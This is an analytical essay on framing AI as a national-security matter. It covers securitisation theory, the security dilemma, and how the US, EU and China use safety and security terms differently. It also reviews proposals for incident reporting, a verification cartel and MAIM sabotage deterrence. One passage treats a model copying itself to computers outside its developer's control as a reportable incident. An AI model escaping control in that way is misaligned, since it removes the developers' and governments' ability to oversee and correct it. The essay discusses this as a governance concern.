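# National-security framing of AI and its effects on international trust and governance

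## What does it mean to frame AI as a national-security matter?

Security framing of artificial intelligence (AI) means presenting AI mainly as a matter of national security. Governments do this in speeches, in laws and in their choice of which agency handles AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how this framing has brought the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency into the oversight of AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

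Observers disagree about how security framing affects relations between states. Some think it makes governments take AI seriously enough to negotiate and set rules. Others think it deepens suspicion and drives an arms race. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary from the study of international relations, partly because both sides use "security" and "trust" in several senses.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

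Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea fully in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the city whose peace research institute produced it. Specialists were then debating whether security studies should focus only on military force or also cover poverty, migration and the environment. The three kept the old, narrow meaning of security as a matter of survival, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, but accepted that threats to survival could arise in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

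Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, describe a sequence that starts with a speaker, the "securitising actor". This is usually a political leader or ministry, though the 1998 book also counts lobbyists and pressure groups, and in the case of AI, scientists have been among the most active. The speaker presents something, the "referent subject", as a threat to the survival of something else, the "referent object", which might be a state, a regime or humanity. With AI, it is useful to identify both, because two officials may agree that the nation is in danger while one fears a rival state that has powerful AI and the other fears the AI itself.

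An audience then has to accept the claim. The relevant audience depends on the speaker's aim. It might be a legislature if the speaker wants a budget, or allied governments if the speaker wants a joint export ban. Whether the audience accepts the claim depends on the circumstances and the speaker's standing. If it refuses, the attempt remains what the website E-International Relations calls a securitising move. US officials, for instance, have presented European reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, regards the outcome as open because European firms can weigh their commercial ties and good experience with Chinese technology against the warning.

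If the audience accepts the framing, exceptional measures follow that a government would struggle to justify in ordinary politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or bypassing the usual procedures.

In securitization theory, calling something a security matter is an act that changes the situation. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship. A state representative who says "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the threat.

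Securitisation theory describes how people come to accept that something is a threat. It applies equally well to a government that panics over something harmless and to one that ignores something deadly, so calling AI "securitised" does not imply that the danger is real or that it isn't. For Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, a successful securitisation means that the portrayal of something as a threat convinced people.

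The theory has gaps. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", which gives the audience little role. The 1998 book made the audience's consent essential, and much later scholarship has tried to explain how that consent comes about. Stritzel (2007) judged that the school had only begun to turn its idea into a comprehensive theory. Other critics objected that officials often securitise an issue without any speech, by linking databases, putting up fences or founding specialist agencies. This last objection matters a lot for AI because an export-licensing office can treat advanced chips as a security matter for years without any minister making a notable statement about them. A definition of security framing therefore has to include laws and institutions as well as words.

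Security talk also comes in stronger and weaker forms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets, and sorted them using a scheme from earlier research. In the threat-based form, the speaker names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. In the risk-based form, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions and safety margins, mostly through familiar kinds of regulation. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh the issue against other goods and settle on a compromise.

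Their clearest comparison is between two official documents. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, passages about militarisation made up 10.67% of the material the researchers coded, and passages about regulation made up 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Two documents are thin evidence for a general pattern, and a national-security commission was almost bound to emphasise such topics. Still, the choice of who writes about AI partly determines which kind of security language they use.

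### Why the theory's authors preferred ordinary politics

Desecuritisation means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary debate and regulation. In their book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered it the better "long-range option" (quoted in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, 2011).

When a state calls something a security problem, its elites decide how far the resulting special right extends, and Wæver warned that power holders can use the label to gain control of an issue for self-serving ends. Secrecy then makes the arrangement hard to reverse, because the public cannot easily withdraw its consent if it never receives the relevant information. The word "security" also evokes an attacker, a defence and a leading role for the state, and Wæver doubted that this picture helps with a problem such as environmental damage. The same doubt applies to at least some AI risks,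 such as an accident with a domestic company's system, which involves no attacker.

Desecuritising an issue does not mean dropping it. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* reserves the term for a move into public debate, as opposed to a move off the agenda, and finds four forms of it in the research literature:

- In "change through stabilisation", the parties stop discussing an issue in security terms although the larger conflict continues.
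- In "replacement", a different security issue takes its place.
- In "rearticulation", the parties resolve the threat that lay behind the original alarm.
- In "silencing", the issue drops out of politics altogether, and people who are still at risk lose their hearing.

The article traces the concept to Wæver's thinking about détente, the relaxation of tension between the Cold War blocs. Stabilisation looks like the realistic version of the concept for AI when great powers expect to stay rivals.

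If Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are right, less AI policy needs exceptional measures than the rhetoric suggests. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and pharmaceutical and aviation companies have comparable duties without anyone declaring an emergency. They think a much stricter regime, in which a government or an intergovernmental agency registers, monitors and controls every system above a certain capability, would probably require securitisation first. The preference for ordinary politics is therefore a default that depends on how serious the danger is. A reader who expects such strict controls to be needed soon has a decent reason to reject it.

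### "The rival will get it first" and "it endangers us both"

In national securitisation, the referent object (the thing to be protected) is the state, and the danger is usually a rival. The argument about AI is then that the rival will get it first. Macrosecuritisation aims to protect something larger than the state, such as humanity, so the argument becomes that AI endangers both sides. Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* because their school had focused on states and similar groups that cast each other as friends or enemies, and had paid too little attention to what happens above that level.

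People make security arguments about AI on behalf of both humanity and particular nations. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for protecting the "free world", represented by the United States, and treated China as the chief danger. The "free world" is larger than any one state, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class the essay as national securitisation. This seems correct, because the essay leaves China outside the group that needs protecting, and that exclusion is what matters for relations between rivals.

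States have a built-in advantage as referent objects. Buzan and Wæver point out that states can easily cast each other as threats, whereas a speaker who wants to protect humanity has trouble finding an audience. Humanity has no outsider to define itself against, and no world government speaks on its behalf. The political scientist Nathan Sears built a theory on this problem in a dissertation whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears argued that the great powers collectively decide whether macrosecuritisation succeeds. If the view that humanity is under threat prevails among them, they may find room for consensus. If a national-security view prevails, each puts its own power first, and macrosecuritisation fails because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". His case studies are the attempt to put atomic energy under international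 control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. That is a small set, and the AI case was still unfolding when Sears wrote.

The contrast is also less clear in practice than in theory. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that worries about AI-assisted biological weapons and orders its own developers to limit what their models can do in biology. The motive is national, but the limits make other countries safer too. Even open rivalry can have this effect. If Washington made AI companies guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by China, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. But a government that thinks in national terms is likely to militarise AI, and in the extreme case might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that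 the choice of referent object matters less than how a government describes the threat and what it then does. Writing about nuclear risk in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) goes further, arguing that security for humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither means to threaten the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so it threatened others whatever the British intended. When Germany built a fleet,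 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British overlooked that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

For Jervis, the root cause is that no authority above states makes and enforces law among them. Even governments that would all prefer restraint may arm if each expects the others to. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

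*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* singles out two conditions that make the dilemma milder: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second may be hard to meet with AI, at least in computer security, where a tool that finds software flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them.

Jervis also observed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Securitisation can therefore worsen the security dilemma. A speech that convinces people at home of a threat makes them feel more vulnerable, and officials abroad can hear it too. Both governments may then arm faster even though neither side's capabilities have changed. In principle, a speech about a danger both countries share could have the opposite effect.

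### What would count as trust, and as governance

People use "trust" between states for three things that do not always go together.

One government may believe that the other really wants restraint. Jervis explains that this belief is never quite enough, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a state that is content today may become dissatisfied later.

**The ability to check the other state's conduct** requires inspectors, sensors, records or some other way to find out what that state is doing, but it doesn't require a good opinion of it. Jervis notes that a state need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger if it could withstand being cheated or would have time to respond. Good checks give a state some of that time.

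Confidence in shared institutions means that governments expect a common body to apply its rules fairly and to keep working when relations between its members are bad. A government might have this confidence in a technical agency while it deeply distrusts another member.

Hostile governments with good inspections may be able to keep an agreement that friendly governments without inspections cannot. Anyone who claims that security framing destroys or builds trust should therefore specify which of the three kinds of trust they mean.

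Judging progress in governance also requires a standard, because governments like to present any meeting as a success. Talks are the least demanding sign of progress, and they mean most if officials keep meeting when relations sour. Commitments are a stronger sign, provided they are specific enough for a state to break. Some commitments, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, are confidence-building measures, which give rivals more information about each other without limiting what either can do. Arms control goes further by setting limits. Verification, the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement, is harder to get because it requires some access to things that states prefer to hide. Compliance is the real test, and it should mean that a state behaves differently from how it would have behaved anyway, because it is easy to keep a promise not to do something that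 nobody wanted to do.

Erosion of trust shows when officials cancel meetings, water down or withdraw promises, refuse access, or breach an agreement without facing consequences.

Jervis's analysis gives a reason to rely more on verification than on declarations. States are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them less harm and when each expects the other to cooperate. Inspections that catch cheating early help meet both conditions, whereas a warm joint statement can at most improve expectations, perhaps only briefly.

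### One capability under three framings

Every row of this table concerns the same AI model, which can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The rows differ in who takes charge, which tools they use and whom they contact.

| Framing | What is in danger | Lead ministry | Typical measures | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Customers and software users | Industry or consumer protection | Tests before release, incident reports, liability, repairs | Developers, software makers, standards bodies, foreign regulators |
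| National security | The state | Defence, interior or intelligence | Classified tests, export controls, protection of model weights, military use | Allies, contractors with security clearance |
| Shared risk | Several states at once, rivals included | Foreign affairs, with technical agencies | Warnings, hotlines, joint tests, agreed limits on targets | Rivals as well as allies, the United Nations |

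The middle row can cover many policy areas. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper that treats AI as pivotal for national security, covers deterrence between states, export controls, information security, military strength and domestic chip manufacturing. Accountability also changes. In the scheme Max proposes, companies that make commercial AI answer to regulators and public opinion, while those who build AI for the state answer to their superiors through secret command structures.

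Real agencies can fit more than one row. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, but much of its work is helping civilian operators protect their systems, which would fit the first row nearly as well as the second. All three framings could also lead to some of the same measures, such as tests before release.

These framings differ most over what to do when the model finds a software flaw. A product regulator would want the software's maker told at once so that it can fix the flaw. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it in its own operations. Officials who think in terms of shared risk would have to consider warning the rival country too, if the flaw is in software that runs power stations in both countries.

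## Do governments mean the same thing by AI security?

English-speaking officials tend to use "safety" to mean protection from unintended harm, such as accidents, and "security" to mean protection from deliberate harm. President Biden's executive order on AI included both ideas in its title, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023).

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The word appears in the Chinese name of the UN Security Council and in the Chinese title of a document that the authorities in Beijing released on 14 September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, calls the document the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in English. Nine days after its release, the Security Council held a meeting on AI. 尚 and 谭 (2026) covered the meeting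 in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Their article uses *anquan* in the meeting's theme ("AI and international security"), in the British foreign secretary's remark that governments must ensure AI is safe, and in the Chinese ambassador's call to give development and *anquan* equal weight. An interpreter translating the ambassador's call into English has to choose between "safety" and "security".

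The German *Sicherheit*, like the Chinese term, covers both safety and security. A good glossary would fix most of the translation problem. But Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the European Union, the United States and China also govern different things under the same vocabulary, a condition they call "structural incommensurability".

### What Guo and Zhang counted

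They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a program to join set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, then move a window 15 terms wide along each text, one step at a time, and record which terms appeared in it together. They chose 15 because that is roughly the length of a complicated policy clause.

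Common words turn up near everything, so raw counts would be misleading. The authors therefore used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that the two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means that they never appear apart. Guo and Zhang dropped weak links but kept some that involved essential terms such as "safety" when the raw count was high enough.

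The remaining links formed one network for each government. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms in its network that it is linked to. The published values fit networks of 50 terms, so the value of 0.367 for "high risk" in the EU network means that it is linked to 18 of the other 49. Eigenvector centrality also accounts for how well connected those linked terms are. Guo and Zhang use it to identify the "executive core", the procedures or sectors through which a government exercises its power over AI.

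| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links (degree centrality) | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Top term by eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated or synthetic content (0.484) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Windows containing that neighbour | 975 | 15 | 135 |
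| Of these, windows also containing "safety" or *anquan* | 715 | 14 | 128 |

In the EU texts, "high risk" is a legal category. The developer of a high-risk system needs documents, quality controls and a conformity assessment before selling it. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, much like machinery or a medical device. In the American texts, education, employment and finance have the highest eigenvector scores. Guo and Zhang interpret this to mean that each sector's regulators and markets decide how much risk is acceptable. They think safety in the American texts means that a system performs well under stress. The core terms in the Chinese texts concern content, labels and service providers. Guo and Zhang think China treats AI as infrastructure that the state has to keep stable, and controls it largely through its output.

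Guo and Zhang argue that the word "safety" triggers a different administrative procedure under each of the three governments, not that officials misunderstand each other's documents. One procedure measures effects on rights and health, another measures harm in a particular sector, and the third measures danger to social order. No rule converts one result into another, so they infer that technical adjustment alone cannot align the three systems, even if all three governments sincerely want to cooperate.

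### How well the evidence holds up

The European result is solid, because "health" occurs often and mostly near "safety", but the American result is much weaker. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows. "Robustness" has exactly 15, as does "reliability", the second-closest neighbour, so each probably occurs only once in the American part of the study. NPMI can give high scores to rare words that happen to appear near "safety". The idea that Americans think of safety as an engineering quality may therefore rest on a single sentence. Among the 20 listed neighbours, "harm" shares the most windows with "safety", at 147, which points more towards protecting people.

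The evidence for "stability" is stronger in the Chinese texts, with perhaps nine mentions, nearly all of them close to *anquan*. But "evaluation" ranks a close second (0.226 against 0.242), and a Western AI laboratory would also associate testing with safety. The Chinese word for stability, *wending*, also has a technical use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to offer a safe, stable and continuous service, where "stable" means reliable for users. A count of neighbouring words can't distinguish that meaning from social order.

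The paper also describes *anquan* as a "super-node" that connects technical and political matters. But in the appendix, "safety" has the same degree centrality in the European and American networks as *anquan* has in the Chinese one (0.2857). *Anquan* also ranks behind 15 other Chinese terms, including "algorithm" and "model", in betweenness centrality, the usual measure of how far a term connects other terms.

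Another problem is that a window of 15 terms could span several sentences, because the program seems to have removed most ordinary words before it measured distances. Working back through the formula from the published scores gives about 2,000 windows for the American texts, 6,200 for the Chinese and 7,400 for the European, but Biden's order alone has many times 2,000 words.

Part of the contrast probably also comes from the kinds of document Guo and Zhang compared, rather than from differences between the states. The AI Act regulates products on a market, so it contains a lot of certification language. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a study of it will find little about them. The top Chinese terms, such as "synthetic content", "label" and "add", look like the vocabulary of a rule on labelling AI-generated material.

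The study also calls all of this securitisation, which stretches the term, because conformity assessments and a sector regulator's guidance on bias belong to ordinary politics. It is better evidence of what "safety" means in everyday regulation, which is useful because the same offices would have to handle any international agreement on AI.

The part of the study on the United States is the most out of date. In its American texts, "privacy" occurs 72 times, "discrimination" 49 times and "security" only 25 times. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and recent official texts from Washington have a different emphasis.

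### What officials say now

Days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). In a December 2025 order, he linked AI leadership to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (White House, 2025). A month later Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a military strategy that aimed to turn the armed forces into an "'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted by Peter Quaranto in an essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace-studies centre. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum about AI in the national-security agencies also uses the heading "Driving American AI Dominance", although it calls civil liberties "non-negotiable".

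The United States now has at least two official meanings of AI security, staying ahead of rivals and keeping attackers out of American networks. The second appears in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026. Its section on the secure deployment of the most advanced models gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector".

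The distinction between safety and security is fading in English as well. Davutoğlu observes in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that AI companies talk about guardrails and alignment while federal agencies talk about reliability and resistance to attack, but that the two increasingly want the same things. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. If this continues, English usage will move closer to the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

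The Chinese government uses the language of security in several senses. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 position paper on military AI in which China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to "strategic mutual trust". These are concerns about relations between states, and an American arms-control official could have expressed them in similar terms. AI is also central to China's latest five-year plan, which calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of ...". Lonergan adds that China views the risks of AI in terms of regime and party security as well as international security. Regime security means the Communist Party's hold on power, so a chatbot that spreads a forbidden political claim can count as a failure of *anquan* (safety or security) even if it works as its engineers intended.

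This interest in content is strongest in China, but the United States has shown it too. In July 2025 Trump barred the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". His order covers what the government itself uses, whereas the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public.

The EU has no counterpart to the American orders on AI dominance, partly because its member states remain mainly responsible for defence and national security. France, which chaired the Security Council meeting in September 2026, urged governments to write common rules within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. This is only one member state's position, but it fits a legal tradition that relies on rules and checks for safety.

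These statements count against one of Guo and Zhang's larger conclusions, that the three governments are not governing the same object and so the premise of competition over a single asset is invalid. Their argument has some merit for regulation. In strategy, though, Washington wants dominance and Beijing wants the commanding heights, and each can understand the other's ambition. The two governments share more of their vocabulary on rivalry than on safety.

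### The "Super Intelligence" order

In September 2026 the United States changed its term for AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI was now "officially called super intelligence", and that the leaders who spoke after him kept using "artificial intelligence". A week later Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, agencies also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026).

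The US executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" did not change its legal meaning. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people. The new term therefore covers a program that recommends films. Statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording for now. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

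In industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that exceeds human ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "AI" and "superintelligence" on federal websites in December. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an AI supply-chain initiative, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for systems at or near superintelligence in the older, industry sense.

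The order is not much of a security framing in itself, since its stated reasons are opportunity and American achievement, but it matters here because foreign governments have to work out what American officials are talking about. In a speech to the Security Council on 23 September, Kratsios rejected any "globalist" scheme to control super intelligence. Under the American definition, he was rejecting global control of all AI, including systems that recommend films. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, translated the term as "super artificial intelligence" in its headline, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, which a Turkish reader could easily take to mean only machines beyond human ability. In Chinese, 尚 and 谭 reported a remark from the same speech as being about "frontier AI technology".

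### When negotiators share a word but not its meaning

If Washington, Beijing and Brussels agreed to tell each other about serious AI safety incidents, they might not agree on what counts as one. European officials would probably look for injuries and violated rights. The Americans might think first of a cyberattack on a power grid, and the Chinese might also include a chatbot's false story that brought crowds onto the streets. Each government could report everything it considers an incident and still be suspected of cheating, which would damage the trust the agreement was meant to create. Something like this could happen soon. Lonergan notes that after the September 2026 summit, the United States promised a channel for "SI incidents" in its account, while China's account referred to "AI".

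Misunderstanding can also prevent an agreement that both sides would want. A Chinese proposal on AI *anquan* may be mostly about testing models before release. If the English version translates *anquan* as "security", an American official may suspect that Beijing wants international approval for censorship. A Chinese official may be equally wary of an American safety proposal if the delegation comes from the National Security Agency.

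Vague terms are useful in diplomacy because they let governments sign an agreement before they have settled the details. But they also make compliance hard to check. An inspector can't look for "unsafe AI" without knowing what counts as unsafe, and by the time inspections begin, each government has an interest in choosing the definition that suits it.

One remedy is to define agreements by events that an outsider could recognise. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Neither proposal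 would require governments to share a philosophy of safety. They could agree, for example, to report any case in which a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, whatever each government calls it. Guo and Zhang recommend "mechanisms of translation" over universal standards, and a list of such events would be a modest example of such a mechanism.

Clear definitions help only where governments want roughly the same thing. At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador insisted that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and Kratsios said that international dialogue must not turn into global governance. France wanted common rules under the UN. The three governments understood one another well enough but disagreed about who should have authority over AI.

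## How could security framing bring states to the table?

Governments that disagree about who should have authority over AI may still conclude that they have to deal with each other. People who think security framing pushes governments towards that conclusion make five separate claims:

- It wins leaders' attention and money.
- It brings in agencies that hold secret information and can test models.
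- It rests cooperation on self-interest, so rivals do not have to like each other.
- It gives hawks, the officials who favour a hard line on the rival, a reason to accept talks.
- It gives allies a basis for joint work.

Any of these five explanations could be true even if the others are false. All five also compete with a simpler one, that governments negotiate when they can see a danger, whatever they call it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. In May the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that high-level concern had grown in both countries after the release. That concern may be enough to explain the talks without security framing.

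### Attention and money

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), written for Stanford University's Hoover Institution and co-authored by the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, argued for a large security budget. It said that "AI safety" had come to mean checking companies' products, and that governments also had to find out what hostile states could do with the most advanced models. At the time, almost all the public institutes that tested AI were short of money, and a handful of companies had most of the expertise. The paper called for a "massive public effort" and described some frontier AI capabilities as part of the defence industrial base, which would give AI a claim on defence budgets.

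Money raised by invoking national security can easily go to something else. Zelikow and colleagues distinguish a "base camp", where governments evaluate dangers and prepare countermeasures, from the "summit", which is AGI itself. They want governments to build the base camp at once, but leave open whether governments should push for the summit. A legislature that has just heard how dangerous a rival's AI could be might fund both, or only the push to the summit.

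Security framing also has a drawback abroad. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND advises a country that leads the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) not to oversell its military potential, because an insecure rival acts on what it believes about the technology. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The advice may be hard to follow, because overselling is probably the quickest way to get a large budget.

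The history of the testing institutes counts somewhat against the claim that security framing attracts money. By Zelikow and colleagues' own account, the British and American AI safety institutes (as both were then called) were improvised responses to startling progress in industry. Both governments put them in civilian departments. President Biden strengthened the security side only in October 2024, with a memorandum that made the American institute a hub for classified work. A rough test of the claim is whether American spending on evaluation rose between the memorandum and the release of Mythos, and by more than in countries that kept to the language of product safety. A jump in every country after April 2026 would suggest that Mythos was the cause instead.

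### What the agencies know

An AI company knows its own model well, but not what a foreign weapons programme is working on. Zelikow and colleagues point out that companies lack the classified information needed to judge the worst threats and have no commercial reason to do so. They want government evaluators to push advanced models into doing what an enemy could train them to do. In some cases, governments would build models specifically for their capacity to cause terrible harm, so that they could develop countermeasures and learn to recognise when someone else is building one. The paper compares this to vaccine research, where scientists have to handle the pathogen.

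Vaynman and Volpe mention an example involving nuclear weapons in their essay for the RAND collection. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it had put its model Claude on a Top Secret system so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, could evaluate the risks. A company can't check whether its model has revealed nuclear secrets that its staff aren't allowed to know.

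Building a dangerous AI project under controlled conditions could help negotiators fairly directly. Inspectors need to know what such a project looks like from outside, and a government that has built one has a better idea of what to look for.

In late 2024, however, governments lacked both the technical teams and the infrastructure for such tests, as the Hoover paper concedes. Money can fix that, but secrecy is a harder problem, because if the results are classified, Washington may learn of a danger that Beijing has no reason to believe in. A laboratory that trains harmful models for defense also looks much like one that trains them for attack, which worsens the security dilemma.

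To measure what the agencies add, two teams could test the same model at the same time, one of them with access to classified information. The agencies' contribution would be whatever only that team found. The reason the agencies became involved is harder to establish. Testing of models for nuclear risks began before any AI-assisted nuclear incident, so visible harm was not the cause, but the reason could be secrecy laws on weapon design, which are much older than the security framing of AI. Biology would be a better test, because so much of the relevant knowledge is public. If defence agencies took over biological testing in one country and health agencies kept it in another, and neither country had suffered an attack, the difference would probably come from the framing.

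### Cooperation without goodwill

Enemies sometimes work together because each wants to survive. *The Coalition*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the Hellenic League of 481 BC, in which Athens and Sparta fought Persia together although they were fierce rivals for the leadership of Greece. On this view, Washington and Beijing could cooperate on AI for the same reason.

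The Greek example is weak evidence about framing, though, because the Persians were going to invade however the Greeks described the threat. Better evidence would be an agreement between rivals that changed their behavior and addressed a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, such as a pact against AI-designed pathogens signed before the first attack.

Self-interest can just as well keep rivals from cooperating. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the US-China race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, yet the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the instability worse. An appeal to self-interest therefore helps only if both governments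 believe they are in something closer to an assurance game, where restraint benefits each side as long as the other shows it too.

Vaynman and Volpe think the race itself could motivate some rules, but they are pessimistic about ordinary arms control for AI, which they place in a "dead zone". Military and civilian AI look alike, so an inspector could check a limit only by examining code, data and deployments that also reveal military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections were more acceptable because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

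Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on dedicated chips or keep them on isolated networks. States could then count each other's AI weapons and would keep the option of limiting some of them later, while companies would gain access to government customers. Vaynman and Volpe find a precedent in long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos and the space rockets were still above ground, so they were easy to tell apart. The superpowers did this for military and engineering reasons, which suggests that helpful distinctions can arise without much goodwill.

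According to a footnote in the proposal, the cartel can work only if no state could eliminate its adversaries by reaching AGI first. Otherwise, the gain from cheating would be too great for any state to risk an agreement. The best-known security proposal for restraint assumes roughly the opposite.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI before it succeeds.

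*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps including missile defences good enough to cancel the rivals' nuclear deterrent. In the paper's example, Russia would not rely on an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Rivals would therefore spy on the project and threaten to disable it, first through covert measures such as cyberattacks and, if those failed, with missile strikes on data centres. A government that expects rivals to disable its project has less reason to start it, and since each side can threaten the other's project, both should hold back.

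They consider the threat credible because advanced AI is easy to attack. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. The supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax".

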